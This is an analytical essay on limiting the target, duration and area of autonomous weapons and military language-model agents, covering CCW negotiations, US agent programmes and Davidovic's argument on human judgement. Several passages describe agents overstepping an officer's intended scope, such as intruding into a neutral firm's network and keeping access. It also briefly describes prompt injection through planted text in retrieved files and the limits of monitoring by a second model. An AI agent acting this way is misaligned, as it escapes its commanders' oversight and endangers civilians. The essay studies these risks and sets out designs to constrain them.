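# Limits on time, area and task for military language-model agents

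## Autonomous weapons, language-model agents and the question of limits

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Proposals to keep such weapons under human control centre on limiting which targets they may strike, how long they may run and over what area. Armed forces are now also adopting language-model agents, in which a language model uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. These agents help to plan campaigns, sift intelligence and work inside computer networks, and they receive their tasks in ordinary language. Limits designed for munitions may not carry over to them.

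### Autonomous weapons and human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and it applies force when that information matches a target profile, a generalised set of conditions. An anti-radar munition's profile, for instance, may consist of certain radio frequencies and pulse patterns, and the munition will dive on whatever emits them. The person who launched it therefore does not choose, and may not know, which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

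The ICRC insists that the legal duties in an attack fall on the humans who use a weapon and never on the weapon, however sophisticated its software. A commander has to judge whether an attack will harm civilians, and this duty is harder to meet with an autonomous weapon because the commander does not know the particular target.

Much of the debate about this problem concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the discussion in 2013. It means that humans must understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Article 36 is named after an article in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Both organisations want states to limit the targets,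 duration and area of operation of every autonomous weapon that the law permits. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols.

People can control a weapon during use, as when an operator watching a video feed calls off a strike. They can also exercise design-stage control, which means fixing what a system can do before anyone uses it. For example, an engineer may limit a munition's target profile to radars, or fit a timer that disarms it, months or years before it is used. Design-stage control matters most where a machine acts too fast for a person to follow or operates out of radio contact, because nobody can step in later.

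### The parts of a language-model agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, how much the system adapts, and how little supervision it needs. They point out that in present systems a human still sets the broad goal. The agent works out the intermediate steps, and a limit would have to govern those steps.

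*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sets out a generic architecture for such a system. Its central component is the model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It cannot open a database or send a message on its own. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the orchestrator or harness, supplies its input and carries out the actions specified in its output.

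Suppose an intelligence officer types the task "map the enemy's fuel supply". The orchestrator assembles a text containing standing instructions from the developer and the command, the officer's request, and a description of the available tools. Each tool is something the software can do for the model, such as searching an imagery archive, querying a logistics database or running a program. The model responds with a request to use one of them, perhaps a search for storage tanks near a certain port. The orchestrator runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model, which now has the list of tanks, may then request shipping records. This loop of acting and observing continues until the model produces a final answer or something outside it ends the run. Nobody set the sequence of steps beforehand, and a second run of the same task may take a different route.

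An agent has its working text within a session, and it can also store notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so what happened last week can affect what it does today. Richard and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imagined system that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the new officer inherits the system's earlier inferences along with its observations, and nothing marks which is which. The software version has not changed, but the system no longer behaves quite like the one the testers examined.

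An agent may also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are instances of the same or another model with their own instructions and tools. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning system receives a campaign objective and splits it among three sub-agents, which work on supply, strike options and what intelligence to collect. The orchestrating agent then merges their results. Agents often communicate with each other in free prose, so the sub-agent that acts on a commander's words may receive only a paraphrase of them.

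### Stated limits and enforced limits

Limits on such a system can be stated or enforced. A stated limit is an instruction in words that the agent must itself interpret and obey. For example, the officer might add "do not enter civilian networks" to the task. An enforced limit is imposed by software or hardware outside the model, whatever the model outputs. Examples include a firewall that passes the agent's traffic only to a fixed list of addresses and a user account that can read a database but cannot alter it.

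Most autonomous weapons cannot follow a written order to stop at a set time, so a mechanism has to stop them, such as a clock that disarms a munition. A language-model agent is unusual because people can give it a limit in words alone and have some reason to expect it to comply.

Limits stated in words can express almost anything a commander cares about, including ideas such as "civilian" or "unless headquarters agrees" that no one knows how to reduce to a simple rule. But such a limit holds only if the model interprets the words as the commander meant them and still follows them many steps later, perhaps through several sub-agents. These limits are also vulnerable because instructions and retrieved documents both reach the model as text. Experiments that Richard and colleagues cite found that models can treat a sentence planted in a retrieved document as a command, so an adversary who knows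 that an agent will read a certain file can try to write instructions into it.

An enforced limit does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions, but it covers only what a program can check, such as an address, an account's permissions, the time or a count of actions. If a military fuel depot and a hospital's heating system share a network, a firewall that lets the agent reach the depot also lets it reach the heating system. Some developers have a second model review the agent's actions before the software carries them out. This review is an enforced limit because the agent cannot simply disregard it, but the second model also has to interpret words and can get them wrong.

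If nobody sets either kind of limit carefully, the system can do whatever its tools allow. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that recommends how to move units around a theatre of operations. It proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas, and also reassigning the unit that screens the main attack one hour before the attack begins. The software treats these as the same type of action, so any permission that covers one covers the other. No commander would regard them as equivalent. The task scope, meaning the set of actions and effects that an instruction authorises, is much narrower here than what the tools allow, and nothing in the system distinguishes the two.

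### Military use in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent programme is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced on June 25, 2026, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. That office became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but its programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

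The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision, and it promises rigorous testing and oversight. The announcement does not specify which systems the agents may search, for how long, or how many actions or recommendations a system may produce before a human decides again. On ai.mil, the department says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This range is compatible with a human decision before every strike, but it involves agents in most of the work leading up to that decision.

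Agent Network's scanning is an intelligence use, and such uses have advocates outside government. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that AI now merges intelligence automatically, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which cuts decision times from days to minutes. They want smaller military staffs built around such systems. Their account deserves some caution because Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents to the US military, and the department's AI office supported the report.

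The US military also has Thunderforge, a planning system from the same company. Under the contract that MeriTalk quotes, AI agents simulate wargames and planning scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action". DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pacific and European commands would receive it first, to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments.

Agents come closest to acting directly on an enemy in cyber operations. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a platform that US Army Cyber Command is developing mainly for offensive missions. It would use agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and to identify and neutralise targets. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The wording Biddle quotes does not specify whose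 infrastructure the agents may cross to reach a target.

The same command already runs agents to defend its own networks, and its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, has been fairly open about how he limits them. Each agent trains for a single work role, as AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reported, and the unit that builds the agents also builds their harnesses. In August 2026 Eubank said that humans still carried all the risk and that no agent had been allowed to assume any (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). By October, agents trained in an isolated test environment were working in the Army's live network while humans checked their work, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Eubank said that none had strayed and that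 the command aimed to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He did not say which guardrails are stated and which are enforced.

Agents are also spreading well beyond these programmes. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that its internal platform had deployed more than 60,000 of them. The examples in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) are modest, such as searching the federal statute book or answering questions on the law of armed conflict, so the figure does not show how many agents help to plan operations.

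Most of these systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human still decides whether to use force. ECHOTRIBBLE is harder to classify. Its agents would choose targets and act against them, but the targets are computer systems, and states disagree about when deleting data or disabling a machine counts as an attack under humanitarian law. Limits written for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover much of what language-model agents do in war, even where an agent's work leads fairly directly to a strike.

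### From a box on a map to a task in words

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its commander can confine it to a box on a map, using satellite navigation, and set a deadline, which a clock enforces. The commander cannot say beforehand which vehicle the munition will hit, but can say that, barring malfunction, it will hit nothing outside the box or after the deadline.

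The officer who told an agent to "map the enemy's fuel supply" has no such assurance. A fuel supply includes depots and pipelines, but also tanker companies, insurers and banks, many of them civilian and some in neutral countries. The agent might study satellite photographs, or it might log in to a shipping firm's booking system. Tankers keep moving, so the map is never finished. The instruction doesn't mention weapons, but the result could be a list of targets by evening. What could limit this agent in the way that restrictions on area and time limit the munition?

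## Why limits on target, duration and area give control over a weapon

The commander of a loitering munition does not know which vehicle it will hit, and relies on limits on area and time to make that ignorance acceptable. Whether these limits are enough depends on what causes the weapon to strike one object rather than another. Richard Moyes analysed this for Article 36 in *Target Profiles*, a discussion paper of August 2019.

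### Force applied to a place and force applied to a kind of thing

With a rifle, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, someone picks a place and a moment, believing the target will be there. Moyes describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The weapon needs only a location, not a description of its target, which can be a bridge, a tent or a parked lorry. Even if the intelligence is wrong, the shell falls short or a computer does the aiming, a person has decided that force should arrive at that place and time.

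With other weapons, a person chooses a type of target, and sensors determine where and when the weapon applies force. Landmines, naval mines, missile-defence systems and some anti-armour munitions work this way. They apply force when sensor data match a target profile, without a person looking at the data first. Moyes calls this the sensor-analysis-force process. It runs within an "envelope" of space and time, and once a weapon is in service, setting that envelope is much of what a commander can still do to control it.

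Moyes wants this category to be wide. Some governments would prefer to discuss only very complex future systems, or to separate "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones. He points out that the weapons on both sides of those proposed lines use the same process, so a mine with a spring in it is a reasonable example for studying the problem.

### The gap between the profile and the intended target

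A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when a weight of more than about 10 kg presses on it. That weight is its entire target profile. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but farmers, most children, many animals and every vehicle also match the profile. An anti-vehicle mine may use a threshold of about 150 kg, which suits its purpose much better because it excludes nearly everyone on foot, but a bus still sets it off as surely as an armoured car does.

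Moyes draws two overlapping circles, one for the things people intend to attack and one for the things that match the weapon's target profile. Where the circles don't overlap, the weapon either strikes something people didn't intend to attack or misses something they did. A profile based on the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might match almost nothing else, while one based on engine heat will also match civilian traffic. Narrowing a profile usually leads to fewer unintended strikes but more missed targets. For example, a tank may no longer match once its engine has cooled.

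Governments have argued about target profiles before, though they seldom used that term. Talks on anti-vehicle mines focused on sensitive fuzes and on anti-handling devices, which can make a mine explode when someone disturbs it. The concern was that either feature could let a person set off a mine meant for vehicles.

Moyes objects to replacing limits on area and duration with a better target profile, such as one that lets a weapon attack engine heat unless it also detects a medical emblem. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, and a weapon that spares only what it recognises puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable. Ambulances come in many shapes, and mud can cover their markings. He also expects commanders who trust such a filter to use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided, leading to more attacks, though he offers no data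 for this prediction. He accepts that some cases are easier, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the surroundings are fairly controlled and only a few kinds of protected object are likely to appear.

### From foreseeing effects to limiting the operation

The case for limits begins with a legal duty. Anyone planning an attack must judge beforehand whether it will distinguish military from civilian objects and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. That requires foreseeing the attack's effects. The commander must know what kinds of things the munition could hit and roughly how likely each is, but need not know which particular vehicle it will hit.

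When a weapon strikes anything that matches its target profile, its effects depend on both the profile and the surroundings. A mine triggered by a 150 kg load poses little danger to civilians on a fenced military road but a great deal on a school bus route.

Testing can establish the profile before anyone uses the weapon, provided testers try it on more than the intended targets. Moyes imagines a system that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general but is tested only on armoured vehicles. Telling a commander that it "targets armoured vehicles" would be seriously misleading, because nobody tested it on lorries. Profiles that a neural network has learned from examples are harder to establish. Matches may depend on features that no person would notice, so testers may not know which harmless objects to try.

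No test at a factory or firing range can show what will surround a weapon when it is used, because surroundings change. A commander can learn what is in a valley this afternoon from drones, patrols and some knowledge of market days, but this information becomes less complete as the area grows and goes out of date as the hours pass. In a March 2019 statement quoted by Moyes, the ICRC told CCW states that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time to the attack". A commander can therefore judge the surroundings only for a bounded place and period, and can foresee the weapon's effects only if the weapon is confined to that place and period.

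This reasoning does not set a specific number of hours or square kilometres, since a week over open ocean may be more predictable than ten minutes over a city. Moyes acknowledges that a boundary does not provide knowledge by itself. A commander who draws a small box around a town but never finds out who lives there gains very little.

A further argument depends on what counts as one attack. Humanitarian law requires human judgements about each attack. If a month of strikes across a province counted as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover them all, and the requirement would mean almost nothing. Moyes concludes that an attack must have boundaries, and that a weapon should not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human decision. For the same reason, he wants people to control scale, which here means the number of times a weapon may apply force before a human decides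 again. He also wants them to control the size of each explosion, because a commander who cannot know exactly where a warhead will go off cannot check who is standing nearby.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the limits interact. Suppose a system patrols 50 square kilometres for 6 hours and can strike several times. New civilian vehicles appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and each has a 5% chance of matching the profile. The expected number of wrong engagements is the product of the four figures:

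0.02 × 50 × 6 × 0.05 = 0.3

The system therefore encounters six civilian vehicles, each with a one-in-twenty chance of being struck. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 26%. Doubling both the area and the time raises the number of civilian vehicles encountered to 24, the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.3 to 1.2, and the chance of at least one to about 70%. These two fairly modest extensions quadruple the expected harm because the number of encounters depends on area multiplied by time.

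In this calculation, a tighter restriction on targets lowers the 5%, the box fixes the 50, and the deadline fixes the 6. A cap on the number of engagements limits the total number of mistaken strikes, however badly the commander has misjudged the other figures. A system that may strike only once can make at most one mistaken strike, although the cap does not make that strike more accurate.

The calculation also assumes that traffic stays at 0.02 vehicles per square kilometre per hour. Suppose a market opens after four hours and traffic rises to 0.5 for the last two. The expected number of wrong engagements over the six hours is then 2.7, nine times the original estimate. A four-hour deadline would have kept it to 0.2. Most of that benefit comes from ending the operation while the commander's estimate of the traffic was still right, and only a little from the shorter exposure. An area limit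 gives the same kind of benefit when it excludes a motorway where nobody has measured the traffic.

Commanders rarely have figures this precise. The 5% is probably the least reliable, since it comes from tests against a mix of vehicles that may differ from the local one.

### The limits in proposals and national rules

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin et al., 2020), a report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the means of control into three types. The first is control over the weapon's parameters of use, which include its types of target, its duration and area of operation, and fail-safes such as self-destruction. The second is control over the environment, for example using barriers and warnings to keep civilians out. The third is human-machine interaction, in which someone supervises the weapon and can intervene. These measures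 can partly substitute for one another. In the worked example, a fence would reduce the traffic figure, and an attentive operator with a working radio link could call off some of the attacks on false matches. The CCW already requires control over the environment for certain landmines, which troops may lay only in areas that they mark, fence and monitor.

In May 2021 the ICRC turned this analysis into recommendations to states. It asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also any that target human beings. For all the others it recommended a combination of measures:

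- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
- limits on duration, geographical scope and scale
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapon only where no civilians are present
- requirements for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The ICRC has since held to the main points. In a December 2025 position paper and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC found it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. For instance, it is unlawful to attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, but a target profile may still match that soldier.

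Article 36's proposals have much the same structure. In a November 2019 policy note, Moyes called for prohibitions on systems that target people and on systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully. Users of any other system would have to control where and for how long it operates and understand what might trigger it, including things they did not mean to attack.

The United States has a related rule in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version required testing to ensure that a system would complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. The January 2023 version added geographic area. A system that cannot stay within these constraints has to terminate the engagement or seek further input from an operator. This is control at the design stage, because developers have to build and test the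 behaviour before a commander sets a deadline.

None of these documents gives a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. Moyes considers caps on the number and size of strikes "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" because the weapons differ so much, and prefers general principles for now.

### The CCW text from December 2025 to November 2026

States within the CCW have discussed the same limits for years. In 2023 their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. From 2024 the group worked from a draft called the rolling text.

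The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) contains two paragraphs on the subject. Under paragraph 7.B, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way to do so is to restrict the scale of the operation, which here covers "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". This is very close to Moyes's argument that limits help people foresee a weapon's effects and that the right limits depend on the case.

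Under paragraph 7.E, which is blunter, states should limit the weapons' operation to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects" to minimise harm to civilians. Paragraphs 7.C and 7.D deal with changes to mission parameters and with deactivation. All of these paragraphs set out what states "should" do, and the group had agreed to them only provisionally.

The phrase "military objects" is loose, but the ICRC reads the paragraph as restricting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its ordinary route before the weapon strikes. A tank normally remains a military objective, so a commander's judgement about tanks stays valid longer than one about buses.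 The deadline is therefore less critical when targets are restricted in this way.

The group's draft final report of July 2026 dropped it. The ICRC asked for it to be restored in a new line limiting use to military objectives by nature. It also urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human control.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. A revised draft had circulated only the day before, according to the document list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. He said that it requires human judgement and control and specifies how people are to exercise them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting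 that the outcome fell well below expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The delegate did not list the deletions, so some of 7.B and 7.E may not have survived. Human Rights Watch was also critical in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

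The adopted report also characterises the weapons it covers, and the chair recorded an understanding of this characterisation that is close to Moyes's distinction. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. The term does not cover a class of objects within which the system determines what to engage, and a weapon that works through such a class still falls within the characterisation.

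The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed negotiations to complete a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A clear majority backed the idea early in the week, but the CCW works by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after removing a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. These details come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which openly supports a treaty. The quoted wording leaves open whether the instrument will bind anyone, and it allows any single state to block it.

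### Whether existing law is enough

The Indian news site ThePrint reported that Russia, the United States and others oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. Russia accepts the need for human control but wants each state to choose the form. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm done in war. Türkiye joined the consensus on the September report on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. Türkiye also holds that these references do not call for constant direct control of a weapon.

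There is a reasonable argument that limits on area and time need no new treaty, because they follow from existing law, which already bars an attack if the commander cannot foresee its effects well enough to judge its legality. On this view, a fixed number of hours set by treaty would work poorly, because six hours over open sea is very different from six hours over a suburb. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would also rule out some lawful attacks, such as one on a warehouse that an army has filled with shells.

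In the 2019 policy note from Article 36, Moyes responds mainly by asking the states that consider existing law sufficient what it implies in particular cases. May a target profile change after activation without a person certifying the new one? May soldiers use a system when they know what it should hit but not what else might set it off? May they use one that will strike both military and civilian objects where the two are mixed? If existing law settles these matters, its defenders should be able to answer. Moyes observed in *Target Profiles* that states had not offered a legal reading on the last question within the CCW.

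He also doubts that national weapons reviews can fill the gap. Each state conducts its own reviews and checks a weapon only against existing obligations, so reviewers cannot decide whether a self-changing profile should be acceptable. The same difficulty arises over what counts as one attack, because a state can treat a long operation over a wide area as a single attack and claim to have made the required judgement once, at the beginning.

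This reply rebuts the claim that the law already gives clear answers. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the right limits vary from case to case, which Moyes himself accepts. The American directive suggests that some opponents of a treaty see military value in limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. Much of the dispute is over who sets those limits and whether other states may object to them.

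### What the argument assumes

The reasoning from foresight to limits depends on four facts about munitions that the participants seldom need to spell out.

The profile stays fixed during use. A commander can learn something about a strike in June from tests in March only if the weapon still responds to the same things. Moyes suggests prohibiting profiles that change in operation for this reason. The worked example would not hold for a weapon with such a profile either, because the 5% would change during flight.

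The weapon also takes only one kind of action. It detonates or fires when the data match, and a commander can learn its rough effects from the manual. The commander can then estimate the harm from how often this will happen and to whom. If the same system could also jam a radio mast, forge an order or open a dam, the expected number of engagements would no longer be enough to estimate the harm it might do.

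A warhead does most of its damage within some tens or hundreds of metres, so confining the munition to a set area roughly confines the harm. Even with bombs this is only approximate, because a strike on a substation inside the area can stop the pumps at a waterworks well outside it.

Finally, a timer that disarms a munition when the operation ends prevents it from causing new effects afterward. Landmines are a well-known exception, because they can still explode when something steps on them long after the battle, and sometimes after the war. CCW rules therefore require mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a mechanism that destroys or deactivates them.

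## A task stated in ordinary language compared with a target profile

A munition's target profile stays fixed while the weapon is in use, but a language-model agent has no such profile. It works from the task it is given, within the limits of its tools, and armed forces increasingly want to state that task in everyday words. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles. The unit wanted people to give commands in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic 2026).

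### Task scope and target profile

The task scope of an instruction is everything it authorises an agent to do. Much like a weapon's target profile, it marks the limits of what a commander has accepted in advance, but the two have little else in common.

A target profile is a fixed test on sensor data. For example, a mine with a pressure plate responds the same way each time a 150 kg load presses on it. Even a profile that a neural network has learned, which nobody can put into words, normally produces the same result from the same data unless someone retrains the network.

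An instruction in ordinary language has to be interpreted, and the agent may understand it differently from the officer who wrote it. One of Moyes's two circles contains the things that match a weapon's target profile. For a mine, testers can identify much of what falls within that circle before anyone lays the mine. For an agent, the circle contains whatever the model treats as permitted. The model determines this during the run, and documents it has just retrieved may affect the result.

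A target profile determines only whether to apply force to a given object. A task scope must also cover the means the agent may use: which archives it may search, whether it may log in to someone else's computer or send a drone to look, and what it may hand to a sub-agent. It must cover side effects too, such as alerting the enemy that someone is watching a particular road.

Profiles and instructions are used at different stages of targeting. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as a long process in which military staffs start with a pool of candidates and apply operational and legal criteria until a few remain. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will carry out only some of the last steps, such as matching a candidate against a profile. An agent instructed to map a supply network works near the beginning,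 adding candidates to the pool. If it misreads the task, it can put a whole class of wrong objects in front of everyone who later handles the list, while a bad profile may lead to a strike on the wrong lorry.

### One instruction and its readings

Suppose an intelligence officer types, "Find and map the fuel supply network supporting the enemy brigade in the northern sector, and keep the picture current." The phrases in this order can be read in very different ways, though most staff officers would probably consider it clear.

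| Phrase | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Find and map" | Study imagery and reports that the command already holds | Send drones, buy commercial data, break into a haulier's network |
| "the fuel supply network" | Military depots, pipelines and tankers | Civilian depots, hauliers, refineries, insurers and banks as well |
| "supporting" | Delivers fuel to the brigade now | Could deliver fuel, or supplies a firm that does |
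| "in the northern sector" | Only the parts of the network inside the sector | Any part of the network, anywhere, because only the brigade has to be in the sector |
| "keep the picture current" | Update the map when new reports arrive | Keep collecting, perhaps through lasting access to other people's computers |

If each of the five phrases has two readings and the choices are independent, there are 2⁵ = 32 different tasks. The wording allows both the narrowest, in which the agent compares satellite photographs of military depots, and the widest, in which it enters the dispatch system of a haulage firm in a neutral country, stays there for months and builds a file on the firm's bank. The intrusion is a particularly awkward case because dispatch records may show deliveries better than any photograph, so an agent could end up there simply because it is good at the task.

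### Vague words, missing steps and unforeseen circumstances

Some of this openness comes from the words themselves. In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled cases and a fringe where competent speakers can disagree. Hart called this feature "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

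The word "supporting" has open texture, so some cases are borderline. A military pipeline that ends at the brigade's depot clearly supports the brigade, while a civilian filling station that sells the brigade a tenth of its diesel may or may not. The officer could set a threshold of a quarter of a site's monthly sales, but would then have to define a site and a sale. A pressure plate that triggers above 150 kg has no such borderline cases, although the wrong object may still set it off.

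Some doubts about wording come from grammar rather than open texture. The phrase "in the northern sector" is grammatically ambiguous, and the officer can remove that doubt by rewriting the sentence.

A clearly worded task would still not specify the steps. Suppose the officer asks for every site within certain coordinates that has delivered more than 10,000 litres of diesel to the brigade since 1 May. This describes the result quite precisely, but the agent could obtain it from photographs, from purchased data or with a stolen password. Richard and colleagues identify an open-ended action space as one of the properties of agentic systems, meaning that these systems arrive at new actions by reasoning towards a goal, and designers cannot list them all beforehand. They add that when someone delegates a high-level goal, it often remains unclear what the agent is authorised to do. Describing the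 goal better does not fix this, because the officer has to decide separately which means are acceptable.

Unforeseen circumstances also leave a task's meaning open. Hart treated them as part of open texture, but they are discussed separately here because better drafting cannot remove them. He argued that rule-makers cannot anticipate every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. For example, those who banned vehicles from the park had never decided whether its quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

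Suppose that on the third day the enemy brigade starts taking diesel from the generator tanks of a civilian hospital. The officer has not considered whether the hospital belongs on the map, so the agent cannot infer the answer from the officer's words, however well it reads them. Either the agent makes a new decision or someone asks the officer to make it.

### Davidovic's argument about initiative and interpretation

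The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that agents which do this kind of work displace human judgement from it. She is concerned with agents that fuse data, meaning that they merge sensor feeds and reports into one picture, and with agents that help to manage a battle. Other military agents may remain compatible with human control, in her view. Her argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Such agents take over initiative. They choose what further information to gather and when to consult a person.
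2. They take over interpretation. They work out what a commander's words require, divide the goal into sub-goals and reorder these as conditions change, drawing on what they have stored in memory.
3. Whoever does these things makes morally important choices and forms the beliefs behind them. Davidovic calls this normative and epistemic authority.
4. Human judgement must, at a minimum, form a key part of the explanation of what happened.
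5. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain why a force struck one target rather than another.

When an agent does the fusion and analysis, human judgement in that part of the process is therefore ineffectual and does not meet the standard states have been discussing in the CCW.

Davidovic supports the second premise with the example of an order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent might create sub-goals for reconnaissance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then rearrange them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person to do it. In another example, an agent rates an area as low-threat, then raises the rating because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. An observer who doesn't know what is in the agent's memory may be unable to tell whether the agent used relevant knowledge or made a mistake.

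The fourth premise is meant as common ground among people who want human judgement in warfare for different reasons, including safety, dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible. Davidovic looks for the least that would satisfy any of them. Under the everyday test she proposes, a human judgement should be among the main things people would point to when explaining why something happened.

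One of the three objections she considers is that humans exercise judgement earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but replies that neither the developer's nor the commander's intent explains much once the agent has repeatedly changed the plan. Another objection is that people can monitor the agent while it works. She doubts that anyone could keep up without a second AI system, which would also have to do some interpreting.

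The objection closest to current military policy is that a human still approves each strike. But a commander who sees only what an agent has selected may contribute little to the explanation of a strike. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's choice of evidence best explains the error.

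This is a conceptual argument, not a finding about fielded systems. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command software she uses as her model, has a language-model agent at its centre. The analogy is still persuasive about final approval. If the fuel agent has labelled a civilian haulier's yard a "brigade fuel site" on the map, an officer who sees only that label and a photograph of tankers has little basis for objecting.

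Her conclusion that human judgement becomes ineffectual is too strong as a general claim, because the effect of that judgement depends on how much the agent may decide. If the map contains a haulier's office because the agent read "supporting" broadly, the officer's judgement explains very little. But if the agent never entered a computer in the neighbouring country because the officer forbade it and a firewall blocked the traffic, the officer's judgement is a large part of the explanation.

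Davidovic argues that even where developers write explicit rules for when to consult a person, a language model would have to interpret them. That is true of stated limits, but not of a program that stops the agent before every new login, however the model interprets its instructions. Her recommendations include parts of the orchestration software that no language model interprets, so her argument is better taken as a case for enforced limits than as proof that limits are useless.

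### The precedent of orders to human subordinates

Courts accept that prosecutors depend on the police, and manage this partly by imposing duties on officers, who may be punished for hiding an alibi. The strongest reply to Davidovic is that armies also depend on subordinates who interpret orders. A captain ordered to find the fuel supporting a brigade decides where to look, what counts as "supporting" and when to radio headquarters, but the colonel is still seen as being in command.

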